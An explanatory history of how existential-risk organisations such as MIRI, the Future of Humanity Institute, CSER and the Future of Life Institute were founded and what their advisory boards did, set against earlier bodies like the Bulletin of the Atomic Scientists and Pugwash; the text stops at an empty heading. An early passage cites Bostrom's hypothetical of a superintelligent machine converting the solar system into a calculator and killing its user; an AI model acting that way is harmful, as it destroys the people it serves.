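# How existential-risk organisations were founded and what their scientific advisory boards did

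## What is an existential-risk organisation, and what is an advisory board for?

An existential-risk organisation studies threats to humanity as a whole, pays for work on them, or warns the public about them. Scientists had warned about single threats, above all nuclear war, since the 1940s. Between 2000 and 2014, a small number of philosophers, scientists and technology entrepreneurs in the United States and Britain founded groups that either took on all such threats together or concentrated on artificial intelligence, which hardly anyone else was working on. The six most important groups are the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the Lifeboat Foundation, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

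Some existential-risk organisations published lists of advisers who were far better known than the founders. The Future of Life Institute's website lists the physicists Stephen Hawking and Saul Perlmutter and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its advisers. It is harder to establish what such advisers did for the organisations than who they were, partly because of charity law.

### What counts as an existential risk

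The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Oxford institute, gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) quote one of his examples of extinction, in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The second half of the definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

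A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. In a book they edited in 2008, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set a rough threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) reports in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. A world war fought with conventional weapons could easily pass that threshold, but Bostrom classed such a war as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. Most existential risks are also global catastrophic risks. A possible exception is what Bostrom called a "whimper", in which a far-future civilisation gradually loses the things we value, because this need not involve any single disaster.

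Others define existential risk differently. In December 2022, the US Congress defined it in law as only the potential for human extinction, as the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* records. Greaves objects to this kind of definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a broader definition than Congress's, which includes any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. They calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results.

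The choice of definition can affect what advisers are endorsing. A scientist can publicly support a warning about extinction without holding any view on what humanity's "potential" is, but Bostrom's definition presupposes some idea of what the future ought to contain.

### Four kinds of body

A university research centre works inside a university, which employs its staff and holds its money. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page describes CSER as an interdisciplinary research centre within the university. The Future of Humanity Institute was another such centre, inside Oxford's philosophy department. An independent institute, such as the Singularity Institute or the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, does not belong to a university and needs its own directors. Grantmakers pay for other people's work. The largest in this field has been the foundation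 Open Philanthropy, which by 2023 had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. A campaign group tries to change opinion or policy.

Several of the organisations were more than one of these at once. Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at first, and according to its *About us* page, most of its staff now work in policy, outreach and grantmaking teams. It has run a peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety research and produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film meant to alarm the public about autonomous weapons. The Singularity Institute did theoretical research while a subculture, the "rationalists", grew up around it and the blog LessWrong. The institute's first aim, Campos and Schiff note, was to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI more capable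 than people at any cognitive task), and it turned to the dangers of such a system only in 2005.

These differences matter in practice to advisers. A scientist who helps a research centre choose its questions commits to very little, but one who is listed on a campaign group's letterhead appears to support the campaign, even if a disclaimer says otherwise.

### Who votes, who is liable, who can be removed

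An American nonprofit corporation must have a board of directors, which is its governing board. The directors vote on the organisation's affairs and are legally responsible for its management, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Advisory Board v. Board of Directors*. They owe it duties of care, loyalty and obedience, which roughly mean inquiring as a prudent person would, putting its interests before their own, and keeping to its purposes and the law. In England and Wales, a charity's trustees hold this position. According to the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee*, trustees who breach their duties may be liable for the charity's losses, although the law generally protects those who acted honestly and reasonably.

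An advisory board is a committee that the directors set up to give advice or to confer an honour. Despite its name, it has none of the directors' powers. Its members may vote among themselves, but the result is not binding.

Two of FLI's founders, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, had already worked with such a division at their earlier institute, FQxI. FQxI's *Our Team* page assigns financial, legal and organisational oversight to a board of directors, and help with scientific planning to a Scientific Advisory Council. FLI has the same two layers. Its *Our people* page lists five directors: Tegmark, Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article names the same five people as the founders. The founders therefore kept control, and according to FLI's disclaimer, its advisers have "no formal role"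 in its decisions.

Rules on removal differ just as much. In California, a majority of the directors in office can remove a director without giving a reason, unless the corporation has voting members, who then hold that power. Someone with the right to appoint a particular director can normally remove that director too. A court can also remove a director for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and the state's Attorney General may bring the case, as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* explains. In England and Wales, the charity's governing document normally sets out how trustees take and leave office.

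Advisers often serve with no written procedure. Where rules exist, they tend to be light. For example, a model text in NCFP's *Advisory board member roles and responsibilities* gives a foundation's advisers renewable three-year terms, no vote, and the right to resign by letter. An adviser cannot dismiss a director or block a grant. An adviser who strongly disagrees can leave, which hurts the organisation more the more famous the adviser is.

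Unreliable titles and overlapping roles make the record harder to read. In California, a person with no authority to act on the governing body is not a director, whatever their title, but an "adviser" who behaves like a director may end up in court over whether they are one. The same people also hold several seats. CSER has listed a co-founder as a member of its own advisory board. The cosmologist Martin Rees co-founded CSER and sits on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* page, which presents him as one of the foundation's own advisers. If Rees wins a politician's attention for the subject, it is unclear which of the three organisations should get the credit. Possibly none should, since he had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003, before two of them existed.

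### What an adviser can supply, and what trace it leaves

Charities set up advisory boards to raise funds, get input on their programmes and gain prestige, among other reasons. For existential-risk organisations, it is more useful to distinguish five things an adviser might supply: advice, reputation, contacts, money and recruits. Each should leave a different kind of evidence.

Evidence of advice can be found in minutes, agendas, comments on drafts and acknowledgements in reports. The best evidence would be a plan that changed after an adviser objected to it. A list of names on a website does not show that anyone gave advice. The annual returns that American charities file with the IRS are also of little help, because the IRS tells charities to report as directors only those with voting rights. Even active advisers need not appear there if they had no governing authority.

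To lend their reputation, by contrast, advisers may only have to agree to be named. The Nonprofit Law Blog likens advisory board members to "walking billboards". Their names appear publicly on letterheads, on fundraising pages and in the opening lines of news stories. But a name in a headline shows only that a journalist found it useful, not that it made a warning more credible. Evidence of that could come from officials, donors or other scientists explaining that they took the subject seriously because of who backed it, or from an experiment comparing the same warning with and without the name.

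Contacts show up as introductions, which are recorded in guest lists, letters and later interviews. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who then became DeepMind's first investor. This is a clear example because the people are named, the link between them is known, and the introduction had a result. It also shows that a founder can make such an introduction without an advisory board being involved.

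Advisers' effect on funding is often hard to trace, though it should be easier to trace than their other contributions. An adviser may give money or persuade someone else to give. Accounts and tax returns show how much came in and when, but American charities generally need not publish their contributors' names, so the evidence tends to come from announcements by the donor or the recipient. Timing can also mislead. If a large gift arrives soon after a celebrated scientist joins, the scientist may have secured it, or a mutual friend may have introduced both the scientist and the donor to the organisation.

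CVs and author lists provide evidence of recruitment, such as an adviser's former student on the staff or a paper that an adviser wrote with a new researcher. Sometimes advisers are recruited themselves. Charities use advisory boards to try out future directors, and they also give advisory seats to departing directors as a courtesy.

### The circles the founders came from

Many of the founders already knew one another, or one another's writing, through three overlapping sets of ideas. Beard and Torres divide their history of the field into three waves and build much of it around these ideas.

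Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, such as by living much longer or thinking much better. A community formed around it in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with the help of the early internet, and Bostrom exchanged ideas with members of the Singularity Institute on the community's mailing lists for more than a decade. Though they were optimistic about technology, these transhumanists founded organisations to warn of its dangers because they thought that the most promising technologies were also the most dangerous, and that the better the future could be, the more there was to lose.

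Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Its followers first focused mainly on global poverty, and many gave to programmes against malaria. But they compared causes by how important, tractable and neglected each problem was, and the last criterion favoured obscure subjects. Because so few people were working on AI safety, many effective altruists came to prefer research on it to work on climate change, without necessarily thinking AI was the more likely disaster.

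Longtermism is the ethical view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. The argument starts from the premise that future people count as much as people alive today. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people could be born if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. Even a slight increase in the odds of survival would then be worth more than almost anything else one could do. Many philosophers reject the premise and hold that we owe our concern to people who exist, not to people who may never be born. Others accept each step but reject the conclusion, which they take as proof that the argument contains a mistake.

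None of these views was widely shared outside the circles, which is one reason respected outsiders were worth having. Rees, for example, belonged to an older tradition of scientists who spoke up about the dangers of their own fields. A well-known computer scientist on a list of advisers could also cover a gap in expertise, at least on paper. Campos and Schiff observe that only a minority of the people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research.

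### The organisations at a glance

Published histories disagree on two founding dates. Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000, but Beard and Torres date it to 2005, the year it turned to the dangers of AI. Campos and Schiff date the Future of Humanity Institute to 2003 instead of 2005. Early funding is harder to establish than the dates. For the first years of AI-risk work, Campos and Schiff mention only a small group of private donors.

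| Year | Organisation | Founders | Home | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Independent, United States | A few private donors |
| Early 2000s | Lifeboat Foundation | Eric Klien | Independent, United States | — |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | James Martin, a technology writer and Oxford benefactor |
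| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Independent, United States | — |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn; effective altruist donors |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Victoria Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre | Independent, United States | Elon Musk, $10 million (2015) |

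## Which earlier organisations supplied the model?

Backing a warning with eminent scientists' names and a patron's money was an old practice by 2000. American physicists were doing it within a year of Hiroshima. They and their successors tried several versions, which differed mostly in how much they expected the eminent scientists to do.

### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1945)

In June 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had done much of the early work on the atomic bomb, wrote a report urging the US government not to use it on Japan without warning. James Franck headed the committee and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, which went to the Secretary of War on 11 June, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). They asked to be heard as scientists who had worked on the bomb and probably knew more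 than anyone about what it would do, not as politicians. They proposed demonstrating it first to Japanese officials and other observers. Few groups could have had better technical credentials for such a warning, but the government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki anyway.

That autumn Rabinowitch and two other veterans of the bomb project, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith, founded the Bulletin to take the argument to the public. It began as a six-page newsletter. Robert Hutchins, the university's president, gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's towards the newsletter and a conference on the bomb, as the Bulletin's former director recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*. Rabinowitch edited the magazine until his death in 1973 and wrote more than 100 leading articles for it, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*.

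Few people outside physics had heard of these founders, and the Bulletin has since added more famous names to its account of its origins. A statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) credits the founding to University of Chicago scientists who had helped to develop the bomb. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer before them. Both men had other roles, Einstein as head of a committee that helped to fund the Bulletin and Oppenheimer as the first chair of its Board of Sponsors.

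The Doomsday Clock, for which the Bulletin is now best known, began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the editors wanted to attract the kind of people who read *Life*, but they had no money for a designer. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the physicists, drew the last quarter of a clock face for free. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it just looked good", and at first nobody expected to move it. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the hand was moved to three minutes to midnight. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit the editor with the change, but Benedict thinks nobody knows who made it.

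The Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists, now sets the Clock every year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists formed it in 2008 by splitting the original Board of Directors into this panel and a separate governing board, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page. The panel consults the Sponsors but makes the decision itself.

### The Emergency Committee and the Board of Sponsors

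Einstein and a few colleagues formed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 to raise money for public education about the bomb. Its organiser was Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had worked with Einstein on the 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. Einstein chaired the committee and signed its appeals. In May 1946 he sent prominent Americans a telegram asking for $200,000 and warning that the power of the atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking". Some of the money the committee raised went to the Bulletin.

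Szilard had the plans, but Einstein's name was the most valuable in this movement of weapons scientists because donors recognised it. The US Army had considered Einstein a security risk, so he had not helped to build the bomb.

The committee was winding down by the end of the decade. According to Benedict, many of the scientists realised in about 1949 or 1950 that campaigning was a full-time job and wanted to return to their laboratories. At about the same time, the Bulletin acquired a Board of Sponsors, through which it could keep using their names while taking up little of their time. ASU News says that Einstein founded the board in 1948, but the by-laws date its first members to 1949. The by-laws list 30 people, including all eight trustees of the Emergency Committee.

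The by-laws survive in extracts that the physicist Hans Bethe (1981), then chair of the Sponsors, sent to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg with an invitation to join. Under these rules the Sponsors were the legal members of the foundation that published the magazine, which gave them a little more standing than most advisers. They could block a new member if more than a quarter of them objected in writing within 30 days. They could also raise matters with the directors, who could ask for their advice. Bethe told Lederberg that Sponsors were not expected to help with management, fundraising or editing, although they could advise on editorial policy whenever they wished. "More importantly", he wrote, the board "symbolizes the concern and the commitment of the scientific community".

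Bethe thus considered the sponsors' symbolic role more important than their advice, and later descriptions are similar. According to a 2015 release from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, sponsors are there to "amplify the gravity and importance" of what the magazine publishes and to give expert advice, particularly on the Clock statement.

Evidence of the Sponsors' advice is harder to find. Benedict remembers the Nobel laureate James Cronin telling her about a debate "on the board" in the early 1970s over whether to publish the design of an atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists decided against it. But this may well have been a debate among the directors, since Cronin was one of 40 people Bethe invited to become Sponsors in 1981. A tribute to the biologist David Baltimore in the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* credits him, as a Sponsor, with helping to expand its work on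 biosecurity, but gives no example of how he did so.

The Sponsors matter little as donors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2020* lists 30 Sponsors and names at least nine of them as donors, in giving bands that add up to no more than about $22,000. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave at least $100,000. If the Sponsors help the Bulletin's finances, it is probably by making other people more willing to give.

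The board has become smaller and has fewer Nobel laureates. It had 47 members in January 2007, 18 of them laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sponsors Welcome Additions* (2007). The number of laureates fell to 13 on the 2020 list and to eight by January 2026.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto (1955) and Pugwash (1957)

In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on the danger of hydrogen bombs. So many listeners wrote in support that he decided to ask eminent scientists from several countries to sign a joint warning. Einstein signed days before his death in April 1955, and Russell released the text in London that July. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" and called on scientists to meet and discuss how to prevent one.

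Ten of the 11 signatories had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. Most had not worked on the bomb, but several had relevant expertise. The geneticist Hermann Muller, for example, had discovered that radiation causes mutations, the basis for fears that fallout could harm people far from any explosion. Joseph Rotblat had been a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

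The manifesto cost little to produce, but the meeting it called for needed funding. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who had made his fortune in the United States, offered to pay if the scientists met in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two people from both sides of the Cold War came in July 1957. Russell and Rotblat turned the meeting into a series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Eaton paid for the first few, but his open support for better relations with Moscow made some American participants uneasy, and the organisers looked for money elsewhere.

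Pugwash asked more of its eminent scientists than the Bulletin asked of its Sponsors, because they had to attend meetings and argue. According to British Pugwash (2025), they attended as individuals, not government representatives, and mostly spoke off the record. It describes the meetings as a channel to the highest levels of government. Participants therefore needed technical knowledge and enough standing at home that officials would listen to them afterwards. Some gave up a good deal to take part. Benedict thinks that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty could have won a Nobel Prize if he had not devoted his life to talks with Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and elsewhere.

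The conferences may have influenced arms control. Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for three treaties: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But Beard and Bronson were close to the subject, since Bronson was running the Bulletin at the time, and governments had their own reasons to sign each treaty. The secrecy that let participants speak freely also left few records, which makes their influence difficult to measure. Even so, the case for Pugwash's influence is better than the case for the Sponsors', because it rests on particular treaties and a way scientists could have affected them.

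### The Foresight Institute (1986)

The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build objects atom by atom. Drexler expected them to bring enormous wealth and cures for most diseases. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world, which he called "grey goo". The founders meant the institute to prepare society for both possibilities.

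The Foresight Institute had no wealthy patron like Cyrus Eaton, and in its early years it relied largely on members' subscriptions and donations. Its early advisers included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Minsky also wrote the foreword to Eric Drexler's book and later supervised Drexler's doctorate at MIT.

Unlike the Chicago scientists, Drexler was warning about a technology that did not yet exist and that he was promoting. Nobody could check the warning against a working machine, so its credibility depended largely on whether scientists in neighbouring fields thought such a machine was possible. Minsky was an eminent computer scientist, but the disputed questions were in chemistry. In 2001 and 2003 Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in print that assemblers of Drexler's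 kind could not work, because the chemistry would not allow atoms to be placed so freely. Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design he had never proposed. Foresight's supporters had no chemist of Smalley's rank to answer him.

Foresight was the closest of these earlier groups to the founders described above. It belonged to the same Californian circles as many of the transhumanists and shared their mixed feelings about technology. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly die out.

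### The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2001)

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, started the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2001 to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from being used. Turner pledged $250 million, but his shares later fell in value and he could give less. Nunn had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

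NTI drew its authority more from government experience than from science. Its first board included Senator Richard Lugar, who had worked with Nunn on the 1991 law, and former Secretary of Defense William Perry. Both were famous, and both could vote on the board's decisions. Turner's position was also new, because he co-chaired the board that decided how to spend his money, whereas Eaton had paid for meetings that other people ran. Tallinn is in a similar position at the Future of Life Institute, where he has been both a donor and a director.

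NTI's results are unusually easy to trace. In 2002 it promised $5 million towards the clean-up of a research reactor near Belgrade, which the US government could not legally fund. The pledge let the American, Russian and Serbian authorities remove enough highly enriched uranium for at least two bombs. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett, a non-voting adviser to NTI's board, funded its offer of $50 million for an international bank of reactor fuel, which would give countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2019.

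### Warning about one's own field

The Chicago scientists, whom Beard and Torres count among the field's forerunners, had built the weapon they warned about, so they were criticising their own work. Many advisers to the newer organisations warned about dangers outside their own fields. Stuart Russell was an AI researcher warning about AI, but Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees were cosmologists.

The change predated AI, however, and had been under way at the Bulletin for decades. At least three of the original 30 Sponsors were geneticists. In 1981 Bethe invited molecular biologists and an astrophysicist as well as veterans of the bomb project. In 2006 Hawking and three other theoretical physicists joined the board, none of whom had made a career in weapons or climate research.

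In January 2007 the Bulletin moved the Clock from seven to five minutes to midnight, citing climate change alongside nuclear weapons. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007), a press report, quotes Hawking, a Sponsor, as saying "As scientists, we understand the dangers of nuclear weapons". The Franck committee had claimed to understand a particular bomb because its members had worked on it. Hawking was speaking for scientists in general, a much weaker claim to expertise but one that can cover almost any technology. The Bulletin announced the change in Washington and at the Royal Society in London, whose president was then Rees, another Sponsor, although the report does not say whether he arranged the venue.

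Organisations can fill the gap in expertise by bringing famous scientists and specialists together. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised an assembly on nuclear war, which Pugwash, the Bulletin and two partners hosted at the University of Chicago in July 2025. The idea came from Brian Schmidt, an astrophysicist and a Sponsor of the Bulletin, and David Gross, a particle physicist. The laureates could draw attention to the meeting, and the experts could correct the laureates' mistakes about warheads.

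Rees is the clearest personal link between the older groups and the newer ones. He was a Sponsor of the Bulletin by 2007, five years before he co-founded the Cambridge centre, and he was still on the board in 2020. British Pugwash also lists him among its patrons, whom it describes as "public supporters and advocates".

Jaan Tallinn moved in the opposite direction, joining the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors in June 2016 after co-founding both CSER and the Future of Life Institute (announcement reproduced by Kearney, 2016, in *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announces the appointment of Jaan Tallinn*). Lawrence Krauss, then the chair, said that Tallinn's interest in AI strengthened the Bulletin's "knowledge base". Tallinn has a degree in theoretical physics and made his name in software, so Krauss was praising his years of attention to AI rather than research in it. Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher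 at Microsoft, joined the board in March 2017 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Meet our new board members*, 2017). Tallinn was still a Sponsor in November 2025, when he took part in a discussion of AI as an existential risk at a Bulletin event that raised more than $235,000.

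## How were the first existential-risk groups founded between 2000 and 2011?

Between 2000 and 2011, people little known outside their own circles founded the first four existential-risk groups. They had no ally like Einstein, whom Leo Szilard and Bertrand Russell could each ask for a signature, so each group relied on something different for credibility. The Singularity Institute had two early donors and later a popular conference. The Lifeboat Foundation built large advisory boards, the Future of Humanity Institute had Oxford's name, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had its founders' contacts among professional risk analysts.

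### The Singularity Institute and its change of mind

In early 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old theorist, was writing about how to build an AI smarter than any human and posting his work to transhumanist mailing lists. That May he rushed out a new version of one paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", for a gathering of the Foresight Institute's followers, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who provided its first funding. The "singularity" is the point when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. At first the institute operated mainly online.

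Its founders wanted to bring that point closer because, as Malo Bourgon explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to give such a machine good goals, a problem he called "Friendly AI", and concluded that the assumption was completely wrong. The institute turned from speeding up AI to making it safe, a problem that researchers now call alignment.

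This turn probably happened before 2005, the date given in several histories, including doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Bourgon, who now runs the organisation, dates it to around 2003, and according to the timeline on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky recognised the problem between 2000 and 2003. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the habit of dividing future machines into friendly and hostile ones to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. The institute did not change the purpose on its tax returns until 2007.

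### Summits, a donor and a famous director

The institute reached a wider audience through the Singularity Summits, an annual conference that it helped found and ran from 2006 to 2012. Stanford University co-operated on the early ones, and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped pay for them. The programme covered AI, robotics, regenerative medicine and devices that connect brains to computers. This breadth probably attracted many people who would not have gone to a meeting about human extinction.

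The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the best-known person connected with the institute. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had introduced many readers to the idea, and by 2011 he was one of the institute's directors. But Kurzweil was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. According to Pueyo, Kurzweil argues in the book that an open free-market system gives the best chance of keeping AI in line with human interests. Yudkowsky regarded this as an unsolved technical problem that no market was likely to solve by itself. Someone who came to a Summit because of Kurzweil's book might therefore have been surprised by the institute's views.

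The advisory board was less famous. An April 2011 version of the Wikipedia article, copied on a blog as *Singularity Institute* (2011), names four board members: Bostrom, Thiel, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing. Most of them were already close to the institute. Bostrom had been exchanging ideas with its members online for years, and Thiel was helping to fund it. Their names could reassure other transhumanists, but sceptical computer scientists had little reason to be impressed because none of the four was an AI researcher.

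Thiel's position was the reverse of Ted Turner's at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Thiel was a donor with only an advisory seat, while Kurzweil, the celebrity, was a director. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that Thiel's foundation had given the institute $1.6 million by 2018, and a donor that large can usually get a hearing without a vote.

During the Summit years, Yudkowsky also wrote the blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI that LessWrong grew out of. They cost much less than a conference and may have helped the institute more, because they brought in Jaan Tallinn (discussed at the end of this section).

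The institute stopped hosting futurists in 2012, when it sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. Timelines Wiki links the new name to a narrower focus on AI research.

### From research to politics

For the next few years MIRI concentrated on mathematics. Its researchers worked on the foundations of alignment and ran workshops for outsiders, and the institute paid for small groups around the world to hold their own. In 2017, worried that powerful AI might come sooner than expected, MIRI added a programme that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

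MIRI moved into politics in 2023, and Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. He explained that MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about persuading people. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, said publicly that they were worried. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

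MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change the "new top priority", with research continuing as a lower priority.

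A colleague at MIRI added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run and that technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Some readers also worried about credibility, and one asked how MIRI expected to convince decision-makers while publishing its main views as LessWrong posts instead of in peer-reviewed journals. Another replied that journals are too slow and that posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often.

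MIRI has kept to its decision. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement against building superintelligence prematurely, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI began by trying to speed up AI, but it now says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop developing AI until someone has solved alignment.

### The Lifeboat Foundation: advisers in quantity

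Eric Klien's Lifeboat Foundation treats its advisers as its main asset. Its *Advisory Boards* page describes the boards together as a think tank whose members include philosophers, biologists, lawyers, AI researchers and space experts. The foundation contrasts them with most organisations' advisory boards, which it claims are too small to do more than give some advice. The page does not give the number of members.

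The foundation says its advisers have written reports and books, drafted proposals for government agencies, given money, organised events, judged contests, written for the blog and joined the staff. Some have commented on grant proposals, and others on web design. If this is accurate, the foundation has received advice, money and recruits from its advisers, which is more than the Bulletin could show it received from most of its Sponsors.

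But the claim is about the boards as a whole, and the foundation does not say how many members did any of these things. A small active group could have produced the same list even if most members were inactive.

Large boards also make each name less informative. The Bulletin's Sponsors could block a newcomer, so a place on their list meant that a few dozen eminent people accepted the choice. A foundation that wants as many disciplines and helpers as possible has less reason to be selective. Its members may do more work than the Sponsors did, but a journalist or official learns little from seeing one of them listed.

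### The Future of Humanity Institute: Oxford's name and James Martin's money

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Campos and Schiff give the year as 2003, but they probably took that date from the founding of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre that hosted the new institute and shared offices with it. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's senior researchers, gives both dates in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the history he wrote as its final report.

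Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, a track record and a home in one discipline, and the institute had none of these. It was able to start because of James Martin, who had funded a school at Oxford devoted to the problems of the twenty-first century, which he thought would be a "make or break" period for humanity. Through the school he provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and a second programme there added £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. He also argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford and took a close interest in its research.

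The Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of the institute's money up to 2016, and private donors gave roughly a fifth. The remaining fifth came from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers risked failing together by relying on the same few catastrophe models. The work was useful, but Sandberg admits it was not a natural fit for the institute.

Funding of this kind meant that the researchers had to work on questions chosen by others. The European Union paid for their first big project, which was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve thinking. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to write papers that other academics would consider respectable. Members of outside faculties sat on the panels that appointed new staff. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal articles and five books,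 some of them mainly to satisfy the terms of a grant.

In return, Oxford made unusual ideas more respectable. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spoke alongside academics. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind. Bostrom had meanwhile been writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute's income rose sharply after the book came out. Before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

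### How the Oxford institute closed

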